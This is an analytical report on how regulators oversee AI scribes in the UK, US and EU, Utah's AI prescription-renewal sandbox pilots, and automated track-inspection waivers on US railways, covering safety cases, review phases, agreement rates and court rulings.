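Neither study shows how often a wrong note harms a patient. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating that question in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that HSSIB began the investigation because hospitals are adopting scribes at an increasing pace, the safety implications are not fully understood, and national work has focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients.

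### Where a scribe becomes a medical device in Britain

Companies that make AI scribes are already selling products that do more than write notes. In March 2025 Microsoft announced Dragon Copilot, which combined its scribe with dictation and could also prepare orders from the conversation, draft referral letters and summarise clinical evidence.

The NHS is buying scribes with later functions in mind. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA sent to NHS leaders on 29 July, tells them to choose products that can connect to the patient record so that they can support more advanced work. It anticipates that scribes will eventually order medicines and diagnostic tests. A hospital that follows this advice will install the connection for these functions before anyone has assessed them.

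On the same day, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) set out which scribes are medical devices. Of its nine worked examples, these are the most useful for telling devices from non-devices.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
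| Arranges what was said into lists of problems, medicines or orders for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Summarises a consultation, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Adds optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Decides which tests are needed and orders them without a clinician's confirmation | Yes |

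A scribe's legal status depends on its maker's intended purpose, as shown by the instructions, labels and advertising. Two scribes with identical software can therefore have different legal statuses if only one maker advertises better diagnoses. A disclaimer does not change a scribe's status if the maker makes medical claims elsewhere.

The line makes some sense for a summary of a conversation, because the doctor was there and can check the note against what they remember. It is harder to defend for a discharge letter that draws on the patient's record, because the doctor may not have read the whole record and would have to search it to find anything the draft left out.

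In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians goes further and objects to treating even plain summaries as clerical. It argues that summarising involves judging what is important enough to include, which can influence treatment. It also objects that the rule depends on how makers market their products rather than on how the products work in practice.

Doctors can also start using a scribe for more than notes without any change to the product. NHS England warns that they may be able to type an instruction that makes a scribe go beyond its intended purpose, for example by suggesting diagnoses. The MHRA expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse, but does not consider that misuse alone gives the product a new purpose. If doctors at the general practice regularly asked their scribe what they had missed, it would be giving clinical advice but would still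 legally be a clerical tool.

When a maker adds a function to a scribe, it must first consider whether the product has become a medical device. British rules require independent certification only from class IIa upwards, so a class I device needs none. A scribe reaches class IIa if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis, such as a calculated probability of disease that doctors are meant to rely on when choosing treatment.

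### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, a scribe can give more clinical advice before it legally counts as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised 6 January 2026).

Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It may not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as those in a continuous heart trace. It must work with medical information. It must support health professionals' decisions or offer them recommendations, so advice aimed directly at patients does not qualify. It must also show enough of the basis for each recommendation that the professional can review it independently and does not have to rely mainly on the software. According to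 the training organisation CITI Program, alerts about drug interactions and lists of possible diagnoses typically meet the condition about supporting a professional.

A scribe that listed possible causes of a patient's tiredness, with the evidence for each, might therefore not be regulated as a medical device in the United States, but the same feature would make it one in Britain under the MHRA's examples.

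The 2026 revision loosened the FDA's policy on software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the 2022 version treated such software as a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate", so makers have to judge for themselves when the policy applies.

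The FDA also gives examples of risk scores that it will not review, including one that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and an established blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, it would need FDA review, because a doctor under time pressure has less chance to question the answer. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not said where the limit lies between these two cases.

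Lawyers differ on how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation, and ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. Single-answer software is less legally secure than exempt software, since it still fails one of the four conditions and the FDA could resume enforcement.

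The condition about independent review, like the general practice's safety case, assumes that the doctor will check. It requires only that the software be meant to make checking possible.

### Narrow and preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One way a system can qualify is by having a use on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage and safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Writing up consultations is not on the list, so an ordinary scribe does not need the Act's exemption for modest tasks.

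Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or do no more than prepare for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's health.

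The maker of an emergency department tool that turns a paramedic's spoken handover into a completed form could argue that the tool is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If an update made the tool propose how urgently each patient needs treatment, it would influence the triage decision and probably profile the patient, so the exemption would no longer apply. The maker initially judges whether the exemption applies, and must document that judgement before putting the system on the market and show it to the authorities on request.

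An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. Medical devices that need independent certification become high-risk by a separate route, with duties from 2 August 2028, and Article 6(3) does not exempt them. That route matters for scribes because EU device law generally requires independent certification for software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

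### Two safety cases for each NHS product

In England, an AI scribe needs two safety cases even if it is not a medical device. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that the maker must write one under DCB0129 and each hospital or practice must write another under DCB0160. The maker can reuse its case for every customer. The maker may know how often its scribe omits a symptom, but only the hospital can find out whether its doctors have time to check the notes. Both standards also cover changes after installation, so both parties should review their cases when the scribe gains a new function.

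NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that it told organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and complete the DCB0160 documents. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes a letter, obtained by Sky News, that NHS England's chief clinical information officer wrote within weeks of the guidance. He wrote that non-compliant scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and warned that they put clinical safety and patients' data at risk. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that NHS England also said the local trust, practice or clinician would be liable for using them.

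Small practices had trouble meeting these demands. SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, said it was unrealistic to expect every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer. It recommended asking the regional NHS board to fund a trained GP to do the job for several practices, but noted that many boards could not yet offer consistent help.

At that time, NHS England also required any scribe that summarised consultations to be registered as at least a class I medical device. It required the same of suppliers that wanted to join a national registry, which it published in January 2026. HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) reports that the registry had 19 suppliers by March. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that they have submitted the required material.

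The MHRA's decision in July 2026 removed the basis for the class I requirement. Class I registration had never involved an independent test of the scribe, so the loss is smaller than it may appear. But device law requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, and it places no such duty on makers of clerical scribes. NHS England has updated its guidance to match the MHRA's position, but still states in the current version that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device".

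Where device law does not apply, more depends on the two safety cases, and many NHS organisations do not have them. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations about all their digital health tools. The 178 that gave a number reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations also supplied safety information, 17.3 per cent of deployments had both safety cases and 70.1 per cent had neither. Only about 22 per cent had the local safety case, which should cover how staff check the output.

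The survey covered every kind of digital tool, many of them older than AI scribes, and it left out general practices. Several organisations said they kept no central register, so some may have done an assessment and lost track of it. But a trust can't use a missing safety case to judge a new function. The survey did not examine the quality of the documents, though Oskrochi mentions safety cases that organisations had copied from elsewhere or failed to update after the system changed. Oskrochi and a co-author have a commercial interest in the subject because both sell clinical safety services, and the co-author also owns shares in Tortus.

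Enforcement of the standards is weak. Oskrochi describes them as legal requirements, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that organisations currently need only "have regard to" them. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law to "must comply", and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use that power. It has been consulting on a revision, with a closing date of 11 September 2026 given in its *Clinical Risk Management*.

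One organisation told Oskrochi that it reviewed older systems when they were developed further or when a serious incident occurred. With a scribe, it could be a long time before an incident prompted a review. HSSIB found signs that the NHS's ways of recognising and reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone will spot new risks. If the patient with the swollen lips had a second reaction, staff would probably record it as a prescribing error and might never trace it to a sentence missing from a note about her knee.

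## AI prescribing in Utah

At the start of 2026, Utah began letting patients renew prescriptions through an AI system made by the telehealth company Doctronic. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes this as the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals, although doctors have so far checked every one. The plan follows the same sequence as the imaginary general practice: doctors review renewals before they are issued, then afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Utah has published the contract, so outsiders can see who authorises each step and on what evidence.

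### The regulatory sandbox

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption, which it got through a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes particular rules for a company for a limited time and watches the results. The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run Utah's. The *Utah Code* calls each sandbox contract a regulatory mitigation agreement. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for schools and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*.

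The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that these agreements exist mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign them. The office must both protect the public and foster innovation, so the same officials encourage companies to run pilots and police those pilots.

### What the agreement waived

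The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may authorise pharmacists to renew Utah residents' existing prescriptions. The state's licensing division agrees not to penalise the company for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, or for breaking certain telehealth rules. One of those rules requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

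The waiver also protects doctors who are named as the prescriber on a renewal but have no direct contact with the patient. The division will not pursue them for unprofessional conduct merely for being named. The office says publicly that licensed professionals are responsible for what each tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". This is only partly true for Doctronic's named prescribers, because the division has promised not to enforce some of those standards.

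Federal law still applies, as do Utah's laws on privacy and cybersecurity. The agreement leaves Doctronic to obtain any federal permission it needs.

### Drugs and escalation

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

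A patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines or something suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that when a reporter requested a normally eligible drug after recently refilling the prescription, the system refused and transferred the reporter to a doctor by video.

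The state has reconsidered some of the drugs on the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, states that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It also proposes requiring up-to-date blood tests for patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list, and recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in a headache medicine.

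### Three phases without a pass mark

Doctronic wrote the safety protocol as part of its application, and part 3C sets out the phases. In phase one, doctors review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before anything goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

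The protocol lists the measures for judging each phase. In phase one, these are the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. But the protocol sets no threshold for any of them. If doctors had rejected a third of the AI's decisions, part 3C would not have required the pilot to stay in phase one, though the office could have ended the agreement.

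The state has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. Each group of medicines now advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. Press reports in January had already described a limit for each drug class, but the signed text did not contain one.

The drug list has nine classes. If the new groups match them, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, a considerable improvement on 250 patients. But the classes are broad. The class for inflammation and pain includes ibuprofen, asthma inhalers and prednisone, a steroid for which the May memorandum proposes extra safeguards. If most of the 250 renewals checked in this class were for inhalers, the whole class could advance with hardly any evidence on prednisone. Even if doctors checked 250 renewals of a single drug and found them all correct, they could miss a rare but dangerous error.

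The Utah Department of Commerce has published numerical thresholds for a later pilot run by Legion Health. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy. It meets the thresholds if doctors agree with over 98 per cent of its decisions on the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements), which they check in advance, and over 99 per cent on the next 1,000 (at most nine), which they check afterwards.

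### Reporting, amendments and liability

Every month, Doctronic must tell the office how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what patients complained about. It must also report any harm that it learns a renewal has caused. A patient with a bad reaction may well go to a hospital or their own doctor, and the agreement does not require either of them to tell Doctronic.

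The office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. The state medical board receives the benchmark results, but the director does not need its consent to make a change. The agreement does not specify which changes need new evidence. Doctronic's protocol allows for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes, and it does not require doctors to resume checking every renewal after an update. An FDA-approved predetermined change control plan would have to be much more specific.

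Patients who are harmed can still sue. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running and monitoring the service. Doctronic must also cover claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from its work in the pilot. The state decides when to reduce human review, but it carries little of the financial risk as long as Doctronic can pay.

According to the May memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for medical malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office proposed that none of these provisions should apply to renewals under the pilot. It now states that its agreements prohibit broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm and require companies to insure or self-insure. The text of the 2025 Doctronic agreement contained no insurance clause, although Becker's Hospital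 Review reports that the company had obtained malpractice cover for the AI.

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the contract in JAMA Health Forum. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that she found it unclear how far Doctronic would be responsible for injuries from prescribing errors. She also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. This is possible in Utah because the director can amend the protocol, though he would have to approve any change in writing.

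### The first results

Doctronic's application relied on a study co-written by the company's two founders. In 500 urgent care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. This was weak evidence for prescription renewals, because urgent care usually deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal decision depends on whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

The state's figures for the pilot's first five months are more relevant. TechTarget reports them as percentages, which are converted below to counts per 1,000 requests.

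| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 720 (72%) | 655 (91%) | 65 (9%), wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Escalate to a doctor | 280 (28%) | 193 (69%) | 87 (31%), thought the AI too cautious |

The AI and the doctors therefore agreed in about 85 per cent of all cases. Needless escalation wastes time, but the office has said it is in no hurry to reduce it. The 65 premature renewals matter more for safety, because if the AI made them at the same rate in phase two, they would all reach the pharmacy before a doctor objected.

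Most of the disagreements might do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic graded the disagreements on a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the office judged that safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

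The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with one another. If so, 91 per cent may be close to the highest rate any system could reach, and Legion's threshold of 98 per cent would require more agreement than doctors have with one another. This is hard to judge because the slides give no figures for agreement between doctors.

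The agreement rate also doesn't capture errors caused by missing information, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The May memorandum lists what a Surescripts record may lack, including recent blood tests, new diagnoses and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these and the AI doesn't find them, the AI and the doctor can agree and both be wrong, as with the scribe's note that left out the swollen lips.

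The agreement does not require the reviewing doctors to be independent of Doctronic. The state has arranged for a third party to validate the data the company reports.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, whose members are mostly doctors, advises the state on medical licences. It learned of the agreement only after the service went live. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that members objected at a March meeting to renewals without an examination and worried about who would be liable. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". The office's director, Zach Boyd, told members at the meeting that individual doctors could not opt their patients out.

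On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension. It argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, so renewals are not a routine administrative task. Without that judgement, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. KUER noted that the letter did not give the reviewers' overall conclusions. The state's main reason for continuing was that a doctor still reviewed every decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

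That was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it justifies only phase one. The board's objection is strongest against the later phases, when the AI can renew a prescription without a doctor's judgement. The letter contains a promise to begin phase two only after consistent safety in phase one, but no definition of consistent safety.

The board gained some influence. It set up a working group that now comments on proposed pilots, and the office says members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised the concerns about specific drugs in public comments.

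### The state's case

The state compares the AI with the care patients actually get. According to the May memorandum, a covering doctor in primary care may clear a queue of refill requests with limited attention to each. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many regular medicines without the prescriber's authorisation. Requiring full health records would hold Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary services do not meet.

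Delaying AI prescribing is also dangerous. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year, and a finding that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Retirements may make staffing worse. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*.

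The memorandum acknowledges part of the counter-argument, that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness and that a pharmacist may know the customer. The estimate of deaths also covers much more than the problem Doctronic addresses. It includes people who forget their tablets or can't afford them, while quicker renewals mainly help those whose prescriptions have run out.

Evidence of benefit is still limited. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* promised to track whether patients got their medicines on time and kept taking them. Three months in, the office had only anecdotes, such as praise for 24-hour access and multilingual support, because it had prioritized safety data.

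The state's ability to reverse the step may be the strongest part of its case. The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and doctors and pharmacists still renew prescriptions themselves. Withdrawal would be harder if many patients without a regular doctor came to depend on the service.

### The FDA's position

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. In January the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue fell outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might leave the matter to the states or eventually require authorisation. Boyd said Utah should look after its own authority and "the FDA is going to figure out what it's going to figure out". By July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill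 prescriptions?* (2026). This does not settle whether the software is legally a medical device, and the FDA could change its mind.

Reducing human review may also change the software's legal position. In phase one, a doctor decides on each renewal, which resembles the independent review that the American exemption for decision-support software is based on. In phase two, the AI sends the renewal itself and only the pharmacist sees it before the patient does, so the exemption would be harder to claim even if the software had not changed.

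### From renewals to first prescriptions

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on 5 October 2026. August AI offers another prescription renewal service, for stable adults on long-term medicines. Expect Fitness uses questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes and draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's system goes furthest, because it can issue a first prescription for mild to moderate acne.

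A Nolla patient photographs their face with a smartphone, and the AI assesses the skin and recommends a treatment. The office limits the AI to treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The AI must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

The newer agreements contain safeguards that the original Doctronic agreement lacked. Two independent doctors must approve each Nolla prescription during the first phase. Regulators must receive a report of any severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the platform then returns to full human review. Third-party evaluators will help vet new proposals. According to KPCW, August AI's pilot also has better links to health records and a new formula for deciding which drugs are too risky.

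The criteria for ending advance review still differ widely. In the table, "hard stop" means a condition, such as pregnancy, that the AI must never overlook.

| Pilot | AI's task | Condition for moving to retrospective review |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | Renewals, 192 drugs | 250 patients, no minimum agreement rate |
| Doctronic, as amended | Renewals, slightly fewer drugs | 250 prescriptions per medicine group and the office's approval |
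| Legion Health | Psychiatric renewals | 250 requests with over 98% agreement |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for acne | Hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Nolla's AI has a lower agreement threshold than Legion's, even though it must make a diagnosis and Legion's does not. The state seems to have reasoned that wrongly prescribing an acne cream does less harm than wrongly prescribing a psychiatric drug, and that a second reviewer adds protection during the first phase.

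The state's slides for the medical board asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals and reported three findings from the Doctronic pilot: the AI tended towards caution, doctors agreed with it about as often as with each other, and disagreements generally carried mild risk. These findings support more work on prescription renewals but have little bearing on acne treatment. Doctronic's AI starts from a clinician's existing diagnosis, whereas Nolla's has to recognise acne from a photograph and detect when the condition is something else.

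Mello warned about a vendor quietly expanding what an approved tool does. Utah instead expanded AI prescribing through separate, published agreements with new companies, and its reviews became more thorough. The slides list Mello among the state's healthcare AI advisers. But when officials defended the Doctronic pilot in April, they stressed that its AI could not start new prescriptions. Less than six months later, they allowed another company's AI to start them, while Doctronic's was still in phase one.

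Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors were still approving every renewal Doctronic recommended and checking Nolla's prescriptions. August AI and Expect Fitness also start with clinicians reviewing the AI's work in advance. The state's published summary of the Legion agreement doesn't include results or the current phase. Doctronic's initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision from the office.

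## Automated track inspection on US railways

American freight railroads have already begun to cut back human track inspections, while Utah's doctors still check every AI renewal. Since 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has let some companies send out inspectors less often if machines measure the track more often. Before then, railroads had used such machines alongside human inspectors since the 1970s. Part of the case for reducing human inspection rests on results from track that people were still inspecting as often as before.

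### What people and machines can detect

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, explains that qualified inspectors must examine track on foot or from a vehicle twice a week on faster main lines and once a week on many slower ones.

A geometry system measures the shape of the track with lasers and motion sensors on a railcar. It records the gauge (the distance between the rails), whether the rails are straight and level, and how far they differ in height. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), the equipment measures gauge to within 0.04 inches, about a millimetre. An inspector with good hand tools is more likely to measure it to within an eighth of an inch. Newer systems need no crew and travel on ordinary trains, so they can measure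 a line often without closing it.

In a letter quoted by Judge Smith (2024) in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, the agency listed problems that automated track inspection systems cannot directly detect: poor drainage, vegetation, bad crossties (the beams under the rails), defective joint bars (the plates that connect two lengths of rail), and problems with switches and crossings. A rotten crosstie might eventually affect the measurements, but only once the rails had begun to move.

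Camera systems can detect some of these defects by photographing the track. Machine-learning software then identifies the components and flags damage or changes since the last run. The cameras can detect a broken tie, a missing fastener or a cracked joint bar, but not a crack inside the steel or a soft spot under the track. In 2023 the agency said that camera systems and other newer tools had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as human inspection, and that no combination of available technologies could find every defect its rules cover. The permissions to inspect less often therefore depend on geometry systems, and railways cannot use camera data to meet the requirements.

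The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, the union for track workers, says that automated inspection can detect only 26 per cent of track defects and that only a person can find the other 74 per cent, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). These percentages probably refer to kinds of defect rather than individual defects. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) counts six kinds of geometry defect in its latest waiver, and a senators' letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025) refers to 17 other problems that inspectors look for, which would make the machine's share six out of 23, or 26 per cent. If the figure was calculated this way, it does not show how many dangerous defects a machine would miss, because some kinds are much more common than others.

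### BNSF's tests

In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration allowed BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, to test fewer human inspections on 1,348 miles of track, mostly in Nebraska and Wyoming. Each phase of the test added automated track geometry runs and removed human inspections, and BNSF had to meet set safety measures before starting the next. The agency's own inspectors examined the track at the start to provide a baseline and later checked reported defects on site. A union challenged the agency's approval of the test, which was given without asking for public comment, but the D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge.

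Five other railroads started similar tests, and none of the six finished on schedule. CSX's test ran for 32 months, but the company never reduced human inspections below twice a week, so the results are evidence about the machines but not about the effect of having people inspect less often.

In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) says BNSF reported that human inspectors found 0.01 defects per 100 miles and the automated system found 4.54. The agency estimated that automated inspection found 200 defects for every one found by a human. Machines are clearly much better at finding geometry defects. But 0.01 per 100 miles is one defect in 10,000 miles, which can hardly include all the bad ties and joints that inspectors report. The comparison therefore probably covers only the defects that the machine can measure.

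The accident record has the same limitation. The agency stated that no derailment caused by track geometry had occurred on any of the test routes by November 2021. Its statement did not cover derailments with other causes, such as a broken joint, which would be more likely to result from cutting human inspections.

In January 2021 the agency let BNSF continue under a five-year waiver and added its 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles. BNSF had asked to include its whole network, but the agency thought differences in weather, terrain and operations made this premature. Under the waiver, BNSF could reduce human inspections to two a month but had to run a geometry car at least every four weeks, and more often on heavily used track.

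### The refusal and the court case

In June 2021 BNSF asked to add 4,717 miles to its waiver, mostly on its route between Chicago and Seattle. The agency refused the following March because an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others was still studying automated inspection. BNSF went to the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, where Judge Smith wrote in 2023 that the agency had "barely articulated any basis at all" for its decision. The agency refused again in June 2023 and gave fuller reasons, including that BNSF had not shown that an expansion would improve safety. The committee ended its work without agreement in March 2024, and that June the court ordered the agency to expand the waiver.

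In the second judgment, Smith held that BNSF did not have to show an improvement, because the law requires a waiver to be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". He also treated the 2021 approval as a binding promise, because the agency had written that meeting its conditions "will allow BNSF to expand". Judge James Graves agreed that the agency had failed to justify its refusal, but dissented from the order to expand. He read the 2021 letter as allowing BNSF to apply for more routes, with the agency still having to assess each one. On the majority's reading, a regulator that publishes conditions for the next stage may lose the right to refuse that stage, even if it later finds a risk that the conditions did not cover.

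The Federal Railroad Administration then proposed to require automated inspection without reducing human inspection. *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) would require geometry runs three times a year on most important track, and states that they are "not a substitute" for visual inspection. Railroads would have to act on a defect within an hour of the machine passing over it.

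### The industry-wide waiver

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight companies, asked for a waiver for all its members. It argued that automated inspection would find defects earlier, expose fewer inspectors to injury and make railroads more efficient. The union also wanted more frequent automated runs, but no reduction in human inspections. On 5 December the agency granted part of the request for five years and opened the waiver to every railroad.

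| | Railroads' request | Agency's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human inspection, previously twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry runs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Deadline for acting on a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours after a qualified person reviews the data |
| Deadline for severe geometry defects | 48 hours | Immediately after the review |
| If there are too many geometry defects | Restore full human inspection after two months over the limit | Restore it the following week |

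The Federal Railroad Administration set the limit at 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and 0.1 for severe ones. This is fairly strict, given that the agency's own inspection cars found 8,452 geometry faults in 188,146 miles in the first 11 months of 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024), though the two counts may use different definitions. The agency also forbids railroads to lower their count by slowing trains just before a geometry run and lifting the restriction afterwards without repairing the track.

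The deadlines are looser than they appear because they start only when someone has reviewed the data. The waiver requires prompt review but sets no time limit for it. At Hatfield, too, the railway had found the bad rail but did not act on it.

A more serious weakness is that both limits count only geometry defects, so a railroad could stay within them even if ties and joints deteriorated because people inspected them less often. BNSF's 2021 waiver also included a measure of defects found by human inspectors. Under the new waiver, railroads must report those defects every month, but no number of them automatically restores the second weekly inspection. The agency can suspend the waiver for any railroad if it has safety concerns.

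FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* reports that CSX planned to start using the waiver on 1 July 2026, on more than 3,000 route miles. The waiver began to cover Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August. Trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and 23 October, after two other derailments there earlier in the year. But the company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced human inspections in the region, so the derailments are not evidence against reducing them.

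BNSF has asked to extend its separate waiver. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, opposes the extension in *TTD Urges FRA To Deny BNSF Request to Waive Track Inspection Requirements* (2025). Congress may also intervene. In May 2026 a House committee approved a transport bill with stronger inspection requirements, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

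### Whether good results justify fewer inspections

Railroads can use geometry systems without a waiver, which they need only to reduce human inspections. In the Smith judgment, the court therefore accepted the agency's view that automated inspection with full human inspection should be compared with automated inspection with reduced human inspection. Most of the railroads' figures don't make this comparison. The railroad association says that automated inspection has in some cases reduced geometry defects by 90 per cent, but a railroad could have achieved that without reducing human inspections. Where a railroad added geometry runs and cut human inspections at the same time, the gain from the added runs could hide a smaller loss from the missing inspections.

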